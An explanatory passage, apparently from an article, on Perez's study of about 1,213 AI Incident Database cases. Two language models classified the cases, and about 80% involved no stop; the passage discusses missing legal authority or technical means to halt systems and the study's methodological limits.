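Perez also examined about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each case using rules Perez set in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, about 80% involved no stop.

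This doesn't mean that 80% of the systems had no usable off switch. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The models therefore also judged whether someone could have stopped each system and, if nobody did, what was missing. This was mostly the legal authority to intervene for fraud, deepfakes and other informational, economic or social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and autonomous agents.

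Using two models from rival laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but both could make the same mistake when a report is vague. The database collects harms, so it is likely to miss systems that someone stopped in time, which would make stops look rarer than they are. The 80% figure also doesn't separate cases in which nobody ordered a stop from cases in which the order never arrived.
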